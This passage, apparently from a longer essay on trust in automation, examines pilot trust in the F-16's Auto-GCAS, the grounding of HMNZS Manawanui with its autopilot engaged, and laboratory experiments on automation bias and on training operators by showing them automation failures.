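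*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists the system's requirements, which say a good deal about when a pilot should not count on it. Auto-GCAS must not start a recovery:

- during landing or aerial refuelling
- when the aircraft is flying too slowly
- when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle
- when equipment that the system depends on has failed

Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves, choose the level of protection or turn the system off. Under the requirements, the system must also record data about every activation.

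This arrangement reverses supervisory control, since the pilot acts and the system monitors. The pilot has little need to check the system from minute to minute, but complacency may instead lead the pilot to fly closer to the ground because the system is there. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who think Auto-GCAS will always save them might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool, although its designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

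### Fifteen test pilots

Pilots resisted Auto-GCAS for years. *Distrust of Automation*, a 2021 slide presentation from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, dates the system's development to 1983 or earlier and describes "fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save lives. The Air Force fitted it to operational F-16s only in September 2014.

Around that time, Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots answered an online survey about their first impressions, their experience and their reasons for trusting or distrusting the system. The researchers then interviewed each pilot for 20 to 60 minutes and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

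Avoiding false alarms mattered most to pilots' trust in the system. They did not want it to interfere with a mission, and they became much more accepting once they saw that it seldom would. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in testing. Its designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past. Pilots could anticipate an activation because two arrow-shaped symbols on their display, called chevrons, move toward each other as a recovery approaches. The recovery also felt familiar because it was the same wings-level pull-up that pilots learn in training.

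Most of these reasons concern design. The main connection to training is that testing let the pilots see the system work, and the researchers recommend giving other users the same opportunity. ASASI's list of what built trust similarly includes surveys of pilots, visibility, transparent design and repeated redesign, but no training course. Nobody compared pilots who had received a demonstration with pilots who hadn't, so the study can't show how much seeing the system work added to trust beyond the effect of the design.

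The sample also limits how far the results apply to ordinary squadrons. Test pilots had deliberately flown at the ground to see what the system would do, which is about the best way to become familiar with it. Operational pilots mostly have to trust it without that experience. Of 142 who answered an online survey, only about 12%, or roughly 17, had experienced an activation.

### From test pilots to squadrons

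*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes a planned four-year study of operational pilots, with visits to F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. The study's goals included recording pilots' concerns and finding what undermined trust calibration.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) presents the first-year results. The researchers interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions had formed and changed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard and whether it had affected their flying. They concluded that pilots generally received Auto-GCAS well and trusted it appropriately. Trust developed through healthy scepticism, reliable performance such as lives saved, and a tendency to attribute faults to hardware.

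Lyons explained the change more simply in *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust* (Giardina, 2016). Lyons said that pilots at first "did not really like" a technology that took full control of their aircraft, but had since learned to appreciate that it could save their lives and did not interfere very often.

Both groups of pilots cared about interference, but it seems to have done less damage in the squadrons than might be expected from the test pilots' priorities. Ho and colleagues had not expected that activations would leave the system's reputation unharmed. Perhaps the nuisance budget had worked and most activations seemed justified. Pilots may also have forgiven an unnecessary pull-up more easily once they knew the same system had saved a colleague.

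Stories of saved aircraft had a lot of influence given how few saves there were. The Air Force credited the system with its first save in early 2015, over Syria, and Giardina's article put the total at four pilots by September 2016. Each pilot would very probably have died without the system, but four saves are weak evidence of how often it works. If it prevented 98% of crashes, four successes in four attempts would happen about 92% of the time. If it prevented only 80%, they would still happen about 41% of the time. The record therefore favours the higher figure by odds of roughly 2 to 1, and a pilot who hears only about the saves can't tell whether the system ever failed.

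The test programme, which included many deliberate dives, was better evidence of Auto-GCAS's reliability than the saves were. A pilot who trusts the system because engineers tested it thoroughly has a better reason than one who trusts it because of a single dramatic story, but both would give the same answer on a questionnaire.

The habit of blaming hardware could also be good or bad. A pilot who concludes that a faulty sensor leaves the jet without protection that day has diagnosed the problem correctly and adjusted to it. But a pilot who blames only the sensor and considers the system itself fine may still expect a rescue, even though the system will not act while the sensor is broken. The Gettysburg's sailors made a similar mistake with their IFF equipment.

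### Acceptance or calibrated trust?

Ho and colleagues based their judgement that pilots trusted the system "appropriately" on interviews. Interviews can show whether a pilot understands the system's limits and has sensible reasons for trusting it. But because they record only what pilots say, they do not establish what those pilots would do with a faulty system, or whether they have started to fly lower.

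Later work has tended to treat acceptance as the result that matters. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots, apparently the same group as in the earlier survey. Pilots who thought Auto-GCAS was more useful also used it more, and this relationship was strong. Pilots who found it easier to use tended to think it more useful, but this relationship was weaker. The result helps anyone who wants pilots to leave the system on. It doesn't show that pilots judged its usefulness correctly, because the same pattern would appear if they greatly overestimated the system.

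*An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the pilots' trust as a demonstration that the system is effective and dependable. This reasoning is backwards, because researchers have to measure dependability separately and compare it with trust to find out whether that trust is calibrated. If high trust counted as proof of dependability, overtrust would be impossible by definition.

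The same paper describes a comparison that found no appreciable difference in how much novice and experienced pilots trusted Auto-GCAS, but raised the possibility of complacency among novices. This illustrates why trust scores alone are not enough to judge whether trust is appropriate. An experienced pilot learned to fly low without automatic rescue and has habits that don't depend on it, while a novice with the same score may never have flown an F-16 without the system.

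Some kinds of evidence would separate pilots who merely like the system from those whose trust matches what it can do:

| Evidence | Pilots who merely like it | Pilots with calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the system on | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| Naming the situations in which it will not act | Often wrong | Mostly right |
| Trust in a jet with a failed sensor | Little change | Falls until someone repairs it |
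| Distance from the ground in training flights | May shrink over time | About the same as before |

The surveys mainly covered matters like those in the top row, where the two groups look alike. A short written test could cover the second row, and any squadron could give one. The third would need a simulator in which the system sometimes failed, with pilots choosing how to fly after a fault message. (Laboratory researchers have run many experiments with controlled failures, though seldom on fighter pilots.)

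The last row needs flight data, which the Air Force should have plenty of. Analysts could take the same training exercise before and after Auto-GCAS arrived and compare how many seconds pilots left before the last possible moment to recover. If that margin shrank, pilots were probably taking more risks because they relied on the system as a backup. Analysts would have to account for changes in tactics and in the pilots themselves, so comparing squadrons that received the system at different times would help.

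Such data would also help to settle whether the chevrons, which help pilots understand Auto-GCAS, also encourage them to misuse it. Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots trusted the system partly because the chevrons showed what it was about to do, but warned that pilots could use them to judge how close to the ground they could get. Ho and colleagues then found in the squadrons that a display cue of this kind had the potential to change how pilots flew. Neither study measured whether pilots flew lower.

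Researchers have begun to run more demanding tests of trust in other systems. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment on the "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in all the machines around it. The experienced pilots who took part could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones. That is much closer to evidence of calibration than a high average trust score, because a pilot who simply liked or disliked all drones would not have made the distinction. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) examines how pilots should divide their attention between monitoring an autopilot that handles combat manoeuvres and their other tasks.

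### How much does calibration matter for a last resort?

One could object that this is too strict for Auto-GCAS. An operator who overtrusts Patriot can kill a friendly crew by doing nothing, but a pilot who overtrusts Auto-GCAS and still flies as before loses nothing, and is better off than a sceptic who turns it off.

The numbers support this objection up to a point. If the system prevents 98% of crashes into the ground, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many dangerous situations to crash as often as they did before. If it prevented only 80%, they would have to get into five times as many. It is hard to believe that overconfidence has made F-16 pilots that reckless, so persuading them to leave the system on was very probably worthwhile, even if some of them overestimate it.

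But the 98% figure comes from past accidents, in which pilots were mostly unconscious or disoriented. Pilots who relied on the system to fly more aggressively would get into different situations, perhaps including the slow or steeply pitched flight in which it must not act. Its success rate would then be lower, and nobody could work out how much lower from the old accidents. Pilots would also have no good way to learn this from experience, since most have never felt an activation and few would survive a failed rescue. Training on the system's limits would therefore be useful, even in squadrons where almost everyone already trusts it.

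## HMNZS Manawanui: a survey ship lost with the autopilot on

The New Zealand survey ship HMNZS Manawanui hit a reef off Samoa at nearly 11 knots on 5 October 2024 and sank the next day. All 75 people aboard survived. The officer steering the ship had not realised that the autopilot was in control, and spent more than three minutes giving orders that the ship did not respond to. F-16 pilots, by contrast, can see when Auto-GCAS is about to take control.

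The Royal New Zealand Navy had sent the ship to survey uncharted water south of the island of Upolu before a meeting of Commonwealth leaders. The New Zealand Defence Force's final report on the loss, *Court of Inquiry*, came out in April 2025. The court heard 64 witnesses and studied the voyage data recorder, which stores bridge conversations and thruster movements. It found no evidence that the steering or power had failed.

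### In hand and in autopilot

The Manawanui steered with two azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to push the ship in different directions. To brake, the crew would turn them to push backwards.

When the ship was "in hand", or under manual control, both thrusters took the angle and power the officer set. In autopilot, the computer held a chosen heading by swivelling the starboard thruster, while the port thruster pointed straight along the ship. The officer could still move the controls, but the thrusters did not turn to the angle he ordered.

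The crew had several ways to tell whether the autopilot was on. A mariner in the gCaptain forum thread *HMNZS Manawanui on reef in Samoa* wrote that the autopilot's panel showed this, although the thread's contributors are mostly anonymous and were not aboard. The crew could also check the thrusters, because under autopilot the port thruster stays in line while the starboard one makes small corrections. The court used this pattern in the recorder data to work out the mode. The simplest method was to order a small turn and see whether the ship turned.

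### Ninety-nine seconds

The survey followed east-west lanes that moved steadily closer to the reef. An officer of the watch had charge of the ship, and a second officer supervised him.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6.04:10 | The ship began a turn to the right, in hand |
| 6.06:20 | The ship was back in autopilot |
| 6.11:13 | The ship turned right in hand, from a westerly course to 340°, towards the reef |
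| 6.13:08 | The ship was in autopilot again |
| 6.13:36 | The two officers discussed drills for machinery breakdowns |
| 6.14:47 | The officer of the watch tried to turn right towards the east, but the thrusters did not follow |
| 6.15:20 | An alarm on the electronic chart began to sound, and nobody remarked on it |
| 6.15:57 | The officer reported "no steering to starboard" |
| 6.16:43 | He ordered both thrusters astern and raised the power to 80% |
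| 6.17:00 | He raised the power to 100%, and both thrusters still pushed ahead |
| 6.17:20 | The captain reached the bridge |
| 6.17:59 | The ship struck the reef |
| 6.18:23 | The officer said he had shut the engines down |
| 6.27:40 | Someone took the ship out of autopilot, and the thrusters responded |

The ship changed mode four times in about nine minutes, and no announcement of a change appears in the log. The last change came 99 seconds before the turn that failed. The officer of the watch told the court that a question from his supervisor had distracted him. The court thought the question should not have distracted him, but that the supervisor could have chosen a better moment to ask it.

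When the officer tried to stop the ship, the thrusters received more power but did not turn round to push backwards, so the ship sped up from about 6 knots to 10.7. At that speed it hit the reef with roughly three times the energy it would have had at 6 knots ((10.7 ÷ 6)² ≈ 3.2).

The crew may have thought a thruster failure was likely. A thruster fault had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand by a day, and the two officers had been talking about breakdowns 71 seconds before the turn failed. Nobody has shown that either fact influenced them.

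They also had reasons to suspect the controls. Both thrusters had failed to respond at the same moment, and two separate machines seldom break at once. If, to use invented numbers, a bridge team forgets the autopilot once in 1,000 turns and a fault stops both thrusters from responding once in 100,000, then a forgotten autopilot is 100 times as likely as a fault when the ship doesn't turn. One contributor to the forum, who said he had made most of the possible autopilot mistakes, wrote that his own settings are among the first things he checks.

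People who arrived later accepted the diagnosis they were given. The officer of the watch told the captain that he had full power astern and the ship was not stopping. She had 39 seconds before the ship struck. The crew then tried a backup control and looked over the stern for an obstruction. Almost ten minutes after the first impact, someone asked, "do you want to take it out of auto now?"

### The first step on the card

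The bridge had emergency procedure cards. For a failure of thruster control, the first step was to switch from autopilot to manual control. If that did not work, the crew had to take all thrust off the affected thruster.

The first step on the card would have restored the steering even though the diagnosis was wrong, and the second would at least have stopped the ship accelerating. Nobody followed the card. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) quotes the Chief of Navy, Rear Admiral Garin Golding, saying that standard procedures should have prompted the check.

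The officer probably had enough time to avoid the impact by switching to hand steering. When he reported that he could not steer to starboard, 122 seconds remained. The previous turn, made in hand steering, had brought the ship from a westerly course to 340° in about two minutes, and he could also have used the thrusters to brake. A minute later, the ship was moving faster, and switching to hand steering might only have softened the impact.

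A rote drill in switching to manual control would have been enough here, even though the Army board that investigated Patriot complained of too many rote drills. Switching does no harm if the ship is already under manual control, so the crew did not need to understand the problem before trying it.

### Courses, endorsements and practice

The Navy required certain officers to hold a "platform endorsement", which certified that they understood a particular ship's systems, procedures and handling. The officer of the watch held one, but the court found that he wasn't eligible because he hadn't completed the required courses. The supervisor hadn't completed all the thruster courses and had no endorsement. The captain had none either, although she had commanded the ship since December 2022.

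The supervisor had served aboard for 16 months and the officer of the watch for about five. Both had operated the ship, but nobody had properly checked what they had learned. The Navy had no authoritative document on the qualifications and experience each post required, and the court thought this explained why officers' training varied so much.

Newstalk ZB quoted a maritime historian who inferred from the interim findings that the crew did not know how to return to manual control. This is unlikely, because the recorder log shows that they had switched to manual twice in the ten or so minutes before the failed turn. They knew how to switch modes but did not realise that they needed to.

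Better qualifications might not have saved the ship. An officer who had completed the thruster training and held the endorsement came to the bridge with the captain, and another endorsed officer took over the thruster controls after the grounding. Even with both there, the crew still took several minutes to find the cause. But this is only weak evidence against the courses, since these officers stepped in after others had already made a diagnosis, on a ship that was grinding against a reef.

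The crew also lacked practice. They had scheduled an hour of engineering breakdown drills for late that morning but cancelled them because the reef was so close. This was reasonable, and drills for engineers might not have covered the bridge card anyway. More seriously, the ship had not completed a "work-up", a programme of exercises that prepares a crew for operations, since it entered service. The court found that the Navy had justified skipping preparations by pointing to later ones, which then did not happen.

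The evacuation exposed a similar gap in training. Only 70% of the ship's people had attended a sea survival refresher at the fleet's pool that September, and the Navy had nothing comparable ashore for practising with the Manawanui's unusual liferafts. The court attributed much of the crew's confusion that night to unfamiliar equipment and recommended that sailors train on the exact equipment their ships carry.

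### Twelve contributing factors

The court named 12 factors that had made the accident more likely:

| Factor | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Training and experience | Key officers lacked courses or endorsements, and the survey leader was new to the role and unqualified for it |
| Survey planning | The survey team had weeks of notice but wrote no plan |
| Orders, instructions and procedures | Some were missing or contradictory, and the Navy's chapter on survey procedures was blank |
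| Operational risk management | The crew did not adequately identify or reduce the risks of the survey |
| Force generation (preparing a ship for its tasks) | The crew had completed no work-up |
| Operational release (approving a ship for a task) | No evidence existed that the Navy had approved the ship for surveying |
| Supervision | Nobody had clearly defined the supervisor's role, and the supervisor did not understand the ship well enough |
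| Violations | People had broken several existing rules, including those on endorsements |
| Haste | Time pressure affected the survey, and proper planning could have avoided it |
| Leadership | Those responsible for readiness, planning and risk assessment did this work inadequately |
| Distraction | The supervisor raised a question while the ship was close to danger |
| Hollowness | The Navy had staffing gaps throughout, and the ship reported 20 personnel deficiencies in a crew of 45 |

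The staffing problem was well known. In March 2024, a defence report called the navy "extremely fragile", with ships idle because it lacked people to maintain them, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday.

Few of these factors bear directly on the autopilot, but most explain why an underprepared ship was so close to a reef, and that affected the outcome. The officer did not shut the engines down until 24 seconds after the first impact. With another mile of open water, shutting them down might have saved the ship even if nobody had thought of the autopilot, though the wind would have kept pushing it towards the shore.

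The Navy had introduced the Manawanui in stages. A seaworthiness board met in February 2020 to consider roles such as search and rescue, and another met in February 2021 to consider diving and other underwater work. Neither considered surveying, and the ship's interim release excluded its survey sonar from operational use. The ship still surveyed off Tonga in May 2023. After a third board met in December 2022, the Navy recorded that the ship's safety case was incomplete and rated the risk as high. It set a deadline of June 2023 to complete the safety case, which was still unfinished when the ship ran aground.

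### What New Zealand has changed so far

By November 2024, before the inquiry ended, the Navy had audited parts of the fleet and begun to apply early lessons about training, risk and procedures. It also paused hydrographic work after the court raised concerns about how the Navy planned surveys. The court asked for a check that bridge officers in key posts on every ship held the right endorsement. In the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), Golding said the Navy had dealt with all of these immediate requests.

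He also said that outside reviewers had helped the Navy examine its risk management and oversight, and audit its training. The Navy had updated its procedures for critical incidents and formed a team to make its plans and procedures more consistent. He announced a longer-term programme to change how the Navy operates.

The court recommended that the Navy set minimum qualifications for every post, write a syllabus and a pass standard for each endorsement, and require people to requalify. It also recommended that the Navy check each person's record against the post before sending them to a ship, and let captains see all their crew's training records.

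On 1 April 2025 Golding accepted every recommendation, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Assembling Authority Comments* (2026). He promised a separate work plan with deadlines, but the Navy does not appear to have published a report on its progress. In March 2026 the New Zealand Defence Force announced in *Charges laid in relation to the loss of HMNZS Manawanui* (2026) that three officers would face a court martial. The captain denies the charges against her, according to Baird Maritime's *Three Royal New Zealand Navy officers to face court martial over Manawanui*.

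The recommendations do not specifically address the autopilot, the thruster card or the layout of the bridge. The Navy's announcements do not describe a new drill for a ship that will not turn, though the Navy may have introduced one as part of its wider work on procedures. Carrying out every recommendation on qualifications would not ensure that officers had practised the step that would have saved the Manawanui.

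### Was this a failure of trust?

It is hard to call this overtrust. The Manawanui's autopilot worked properly, holding the 340° heading somebody had set, and the officer of the watch tried to override it with every control he thought he had.

Even if he had trusted the autopilot half as much, he would have done the same things from 6.14:47 onwards, because he believed it was off. He made a mode error, since his orders would have worked under manual control. The crew of the McCain had likewise mistaken a control setting for a steering failure.

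Trust may have mattered earlier, when someone chose to engage the autopilot on a heading towards a reef that was minutes away. A person who trusted it less might have steered by hand. But the choice was defensible, because surveying requires very straight lines and several mariners in the forum said that an autopilot steers them better than a person can. Perhaps the officers also felt free to talk about drills because the autopilot was steering. That might count as complacency, though it would have harmed them only if they forgot about the autopilot.

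The crew decided that working thrusters had failed, so if they misjudged any machinery, they trusted it too little. A course warning them that automation often fails could have made this worse by encouraging them to blame the thrusters. Training in trust could have helped them decide whether to use an autopilot near land, but it would have helped little once the officer had lost track of which mode the ship was in.

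### Drills and clearer controls

The forum's contributors suggest a simple routine in which whoever changes the mode says so aloud, someone else confirms it, and they then test the steering. If the routine took ten seconds, the crew would have spent 40 seconds on it across the four mode changes before the grounding. The supervisor would also have known which mode the ship was in, so two people would have had to forget that the autopilot was on for the mistake to go unnoticed.

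The routine could still fail, because people tend to drop routines when they are busy or have changed modes without trouble many times. A second drill would cover that case by training the officer to switch to manual control whenever the ship doesn't respond, and to look for the cause afterwards. An instructor could test this in a simulator by secretly leaving the autopilot on before a turn and timing how long the officer takes to switch.

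Design could help too. Some of the mariners blamed the crew entirely, but one said sailors should not need ten minutes to work out how to turn a system off. Both complaints have some merit, because an officer looking at the thruster controls and the reef can miss a panel that correctly shows the mode. The New Zealand Defence Force said in its interim findings that the court had identified no problem with how the thruster controls performed, but they could have worked correctly without making the mode obvious.

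An extra warning light or alarm might not have been enough, since nobody remarked on the chart alarm that sounded for the last two and a half minutes. It might be better if the autopilot disengaged when an officer moved the thruster controls firmly, as cruise control does when a driver brakes. The officer's first attempt to turn would then have worked. But someone who knocked a control by accident could switch the autopilot off without noticing, so the system would have to announce the change.

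The Navy would also need to make any such change on every ship, or sailors who moved between ships would face the same difficulty as those lent to the McCain. Golding said New Zealand's ships already have so little in common that sailors must constantly adapt to new procedures.

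## Laboratory experiments: what operators learn from seeing automation fail

The Manawanui inquiry could establish what the officers did, but not what better-trained officers would have done. Psychologists can test that kind of question, at least with simple machines and student volunteers. They train two groups differently, make the machine fail without warning, and count how many people in each group notice.

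The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran many of the relevant experiments. In general, people who have seen a machine fail get better at catching that kind of failure, but there is little evidence that they get better at catching other kinds.

### A spacecraft cabin and its repair adviser

The Berlin participants looked after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system controls oxygen, pressure and other conditions automatically until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve. An automated aid then sounds an alarm, diagnoses the fault and, in most versions, recommends what to do. The operator sends a repair order, which takes 60 seconds to work. If the diagnosis is wrong, the repair doesn't fix the fault.

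The aid can miss a fault, so that no alarm sounds, or it can sound the alarm but give a wrong diagnosis. An operator who also misses the fault makes an omission error, and one who orders the wrong repair makes a commission error.

Operators can catch both failures by looking at tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. Each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer's log shows which readings a person opened and when. Clicks during quiet periods show how closely they watch for faults the aid may have missed, and clicks between the alarm and the repair order show how thoroughly they check the diagnosis. Two small extra jobs also compete for the operator's attention.

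For each diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings that would confirm or refute it, and considered operators complacent to some degree if they checked fewer than all of them. This is a strict standard when the aid is nearly always right.

Participants spent their first session, about four hours, learning to find and repair faults without the aid. Hawley's team had asked whether Patriot soldiers should also start on a less automated system. The Berlin experiments can't show whether they should, because every participant started without the aid.

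### Two missed faults in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. They told all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and asked them to cross-check it. The aid then missed two of the ten training faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the other half. After each 20-minute training period, the experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults, so any who had overlooked a fault that the aid missed found out.

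The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Saw missed faults in training | Heard only that failures could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute in quiet periods | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
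| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

The difference at the first missed fault is very large, even though the groups were small (the percentages are consistent with two people out of 11 and eight out of ten). A warning in words had much less effect than two failures followed by feedback.

By the second missed fault, however, the groups were almost level. The second group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the first group had learned in training. The training therefore taught the lesson earlier, and its value depends on how much harm the first failure would have done. A failure in the simulator did no harm, but a Patriot crew's first failure could lead them to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

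The last row shows that seeing the aid miss faults did not make students more careful about its diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before ordering a repair, and 74% of all students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end. By then the aid had missed two faults during the test itself, so most of them had good reason to know it was fallible.

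That also makes the final comparison harder to interpret, because both groups had experienced missed faults by then. With only 23 people, the experiment would usually have failed to detect a fall in commission errors from, say, 75% to 50%. The results therefore don't establish that seeing missed faults has no effect on how people treat diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2006, that supports this finding. In it, the aid gave some trainees false diagnoses instead of missing faults. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they didn't look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent. If seeing failures simply made people more suspicious, both kinds of checking should have increased in both experiments.

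### Learning which part to distrust

Bahner and colleagues reasonably regard this specificity as desirable. Lee and See wanted trust to be specific to the function in use. The students had seen the alarm fail twice in ten faults and the diagnosis succeed every time it appeared, and adjusted to each accordingly.

But the experimenter had chosen those ten faults, so the aid's record in training was weak evidence of how accurate its later diagnoses would be. The students had also been told in general terms that the aid could fail, but they seem to have given this much less weight than what they had seen.

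The researchers advise letting trainees experience failures of every automated function. This is easy enough with an aid that has two functions, but a warship's combat system has far more, and each may fail in several ways. Instructors can also stage only the failures they know about, so they could not have staged the F-35 software anomaly before the crash at Eglin.

Hawley's team had this problem in mind when it proposed surprises for Patriot crews. The Berlin results support its warning that replaying old accidents would not be enough. They don't show whether varied surprises would produce a general habit of checking, because each group of trainees saw only one kind of failure. Researchers could test this by staging the same failure repeatedly for one group and several different failures for another, then giving both groups a new failure.

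Bahner and colleagues contrast their result with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, in which distrust of one part of a system spread to other parts. Spreading distrust would help trainees catch new kinds of failure, but it would also make them doubt functions that work well. It is not clear what determines whether distrust spreads. In the Berlin experiment, the same aid provided both the alarm and the diagnosis, so people can evidently separate two functions even when one device performs both.

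In a later experiment with a similar simulation, forty-five participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults or sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, all of them faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis, as in the Berlin experiment. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did. This suggests that instructors with time for only one kind of failure should stage wrong diagnoses.

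### Warned, and still wrong

In the experiments so far, the comparison group received a warning. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, show in more detail what people do after only a warning.

Their first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. Another had an aid that only diagnosed faults, a third had one that also recommended actions, and the fourth had one that also carried out those actions once the operator approved. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the nineteenth wrong.

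Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the fault correctly. The aid made students worse at diagnosing this fault, by about the same amount whichever version they used.

On the other 18 faults, students with an aid were right almost every time, while those without one were right about 91% of the time. Over all 19 faults, that comes to about 0.4 wrong repairs per student with an aid and 1.7 without one. An inquiry that examined only the nineteenth fault would probably recommend relying less on the aid, but people who responded by going back to manual diagnosis would make about four times as many mistakes.

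The students did appear to take the warning seriously. On average they opened 93.5% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, and this did not fall as the session went on. They saved effort by dropping readings that were merely useful. They checked a little less when checking was more work, completing 97.6% of the steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complicated. With the most complicated faults, students using the most automated aid tended to skip the steps that required them to operate the system themselves. (Every student with an aid got the warning, so the experiment can't show how much they would have checked without it.)

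But checking protected them less than one would expect. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people keep checking but stop taking in what they look at.

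### One earlier failure

The researchers followed up with a second experiment, with 88 students and only the most automated aid. (*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.) For half the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed the final, wrong diagnosis.

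| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Experiencing one earlier failure cut the error rate by more than three quarters. The result is only just statistically significant under an exact test suited to such small counts (p ≈ 0.049). Both failures were wrong diagnoses, so this is further evidence that people learn to catch a kind of failure they have met, but it doesn't show whether they learn to catch other kinds.

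The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no detectable difference, although the researchers had expected a longer run to make people more careless. Students with no earlier failure did better after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but these numbers are too small to mean much. The longest session lasted only two hours, and operators who see a machine work for years may well behave differently.

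In the groups with longer sessions, students rated their trust in the aid before each half-hour block and at the end. Trust dropped sharply after the early failure, then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, though it stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. Students who had seen the early failure also checked more, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0% for the others, and this gap showed no sign of closing even as their trust recovered.

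A service that used a trust questionnaire to evaluate its training could therefore conclude that the effect was fading even though crews were still checking the automation as carefully as ever. The survey of fighter pilots about Auto-GCAS has the same weakness.

To examine the looking-but-not-seeing effect, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 people who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't give a clear reason for following it anyway.

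Something similar may have happened on the Vincennes, where sailors reported that an aircraft was descending while their screens showed it climbing. Expectations can apparently change what people read on a display as well as what they conclude from it. Of the 77 students who caught the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked.

According to their answers, ten of the 11 students either did not look or did not take in what they saw. This suggests that most of the errors did not come from a considered decision to trust the aid over themselves. Telling such people to trust the aid less may not help much, because they were not really weighing its advice against anything.

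They also suggest a better way to examine operators. An instructor who graded only whether trainees opened the right displays would have given full marks to those five students and to the 11 in the first experiment. Asking trainees to say what the display shows before they name a decision is a harder test. It might also be a useful drill, but the Berlin group asked people only after they had decided, so it did not test whether saying aloud what the display shows prevents errors.

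### Explaining automation bias to people

A course can also teach people about the errors themselves. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tried this in research for NASA. In *Automation*, she describes a computer task loosely based on flying. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, watched several gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events and indicated which button to press.

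In one experiment, Skitka compared students who had the aid with students who did not, 80 in all. She told those with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them.

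These students estimated, on average, that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Their answers suggest that they undertrusted the aid, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. They still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without the aid.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students. Forty-eight worked alone and the other 96 worked in pairs. She gave them one of three kinds of training:

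- They could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map.
- They had to check every instruction.
- They had to check every instruction, and they also heard that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

For half the participants in each group, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction from the aid.

The training about bias reduced commission errors. People who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those told only that they could check. Those told that they had to check followed 3.31. None of the training affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The "Verify" prompt affected neither type of error. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, appears to report the same experiment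 and reaches the same conclusion about the training.

The evidence is a little weaker than Skitka reports. The paper gives a test statistic (F) of 12.80 for the effect of training on commission errors, which seems too large for the averages and standard deviations reported with it. If each group had 32 individuals or pairs, those figures imply an F of about 3.8. The overall effect would still be significant (p ≈ 0.03), as would the difference between the first and third groups. The difference between the second and third groups would not be significant, so it would be unclear whether learning about automation bias adds much to a firm instruction to check.

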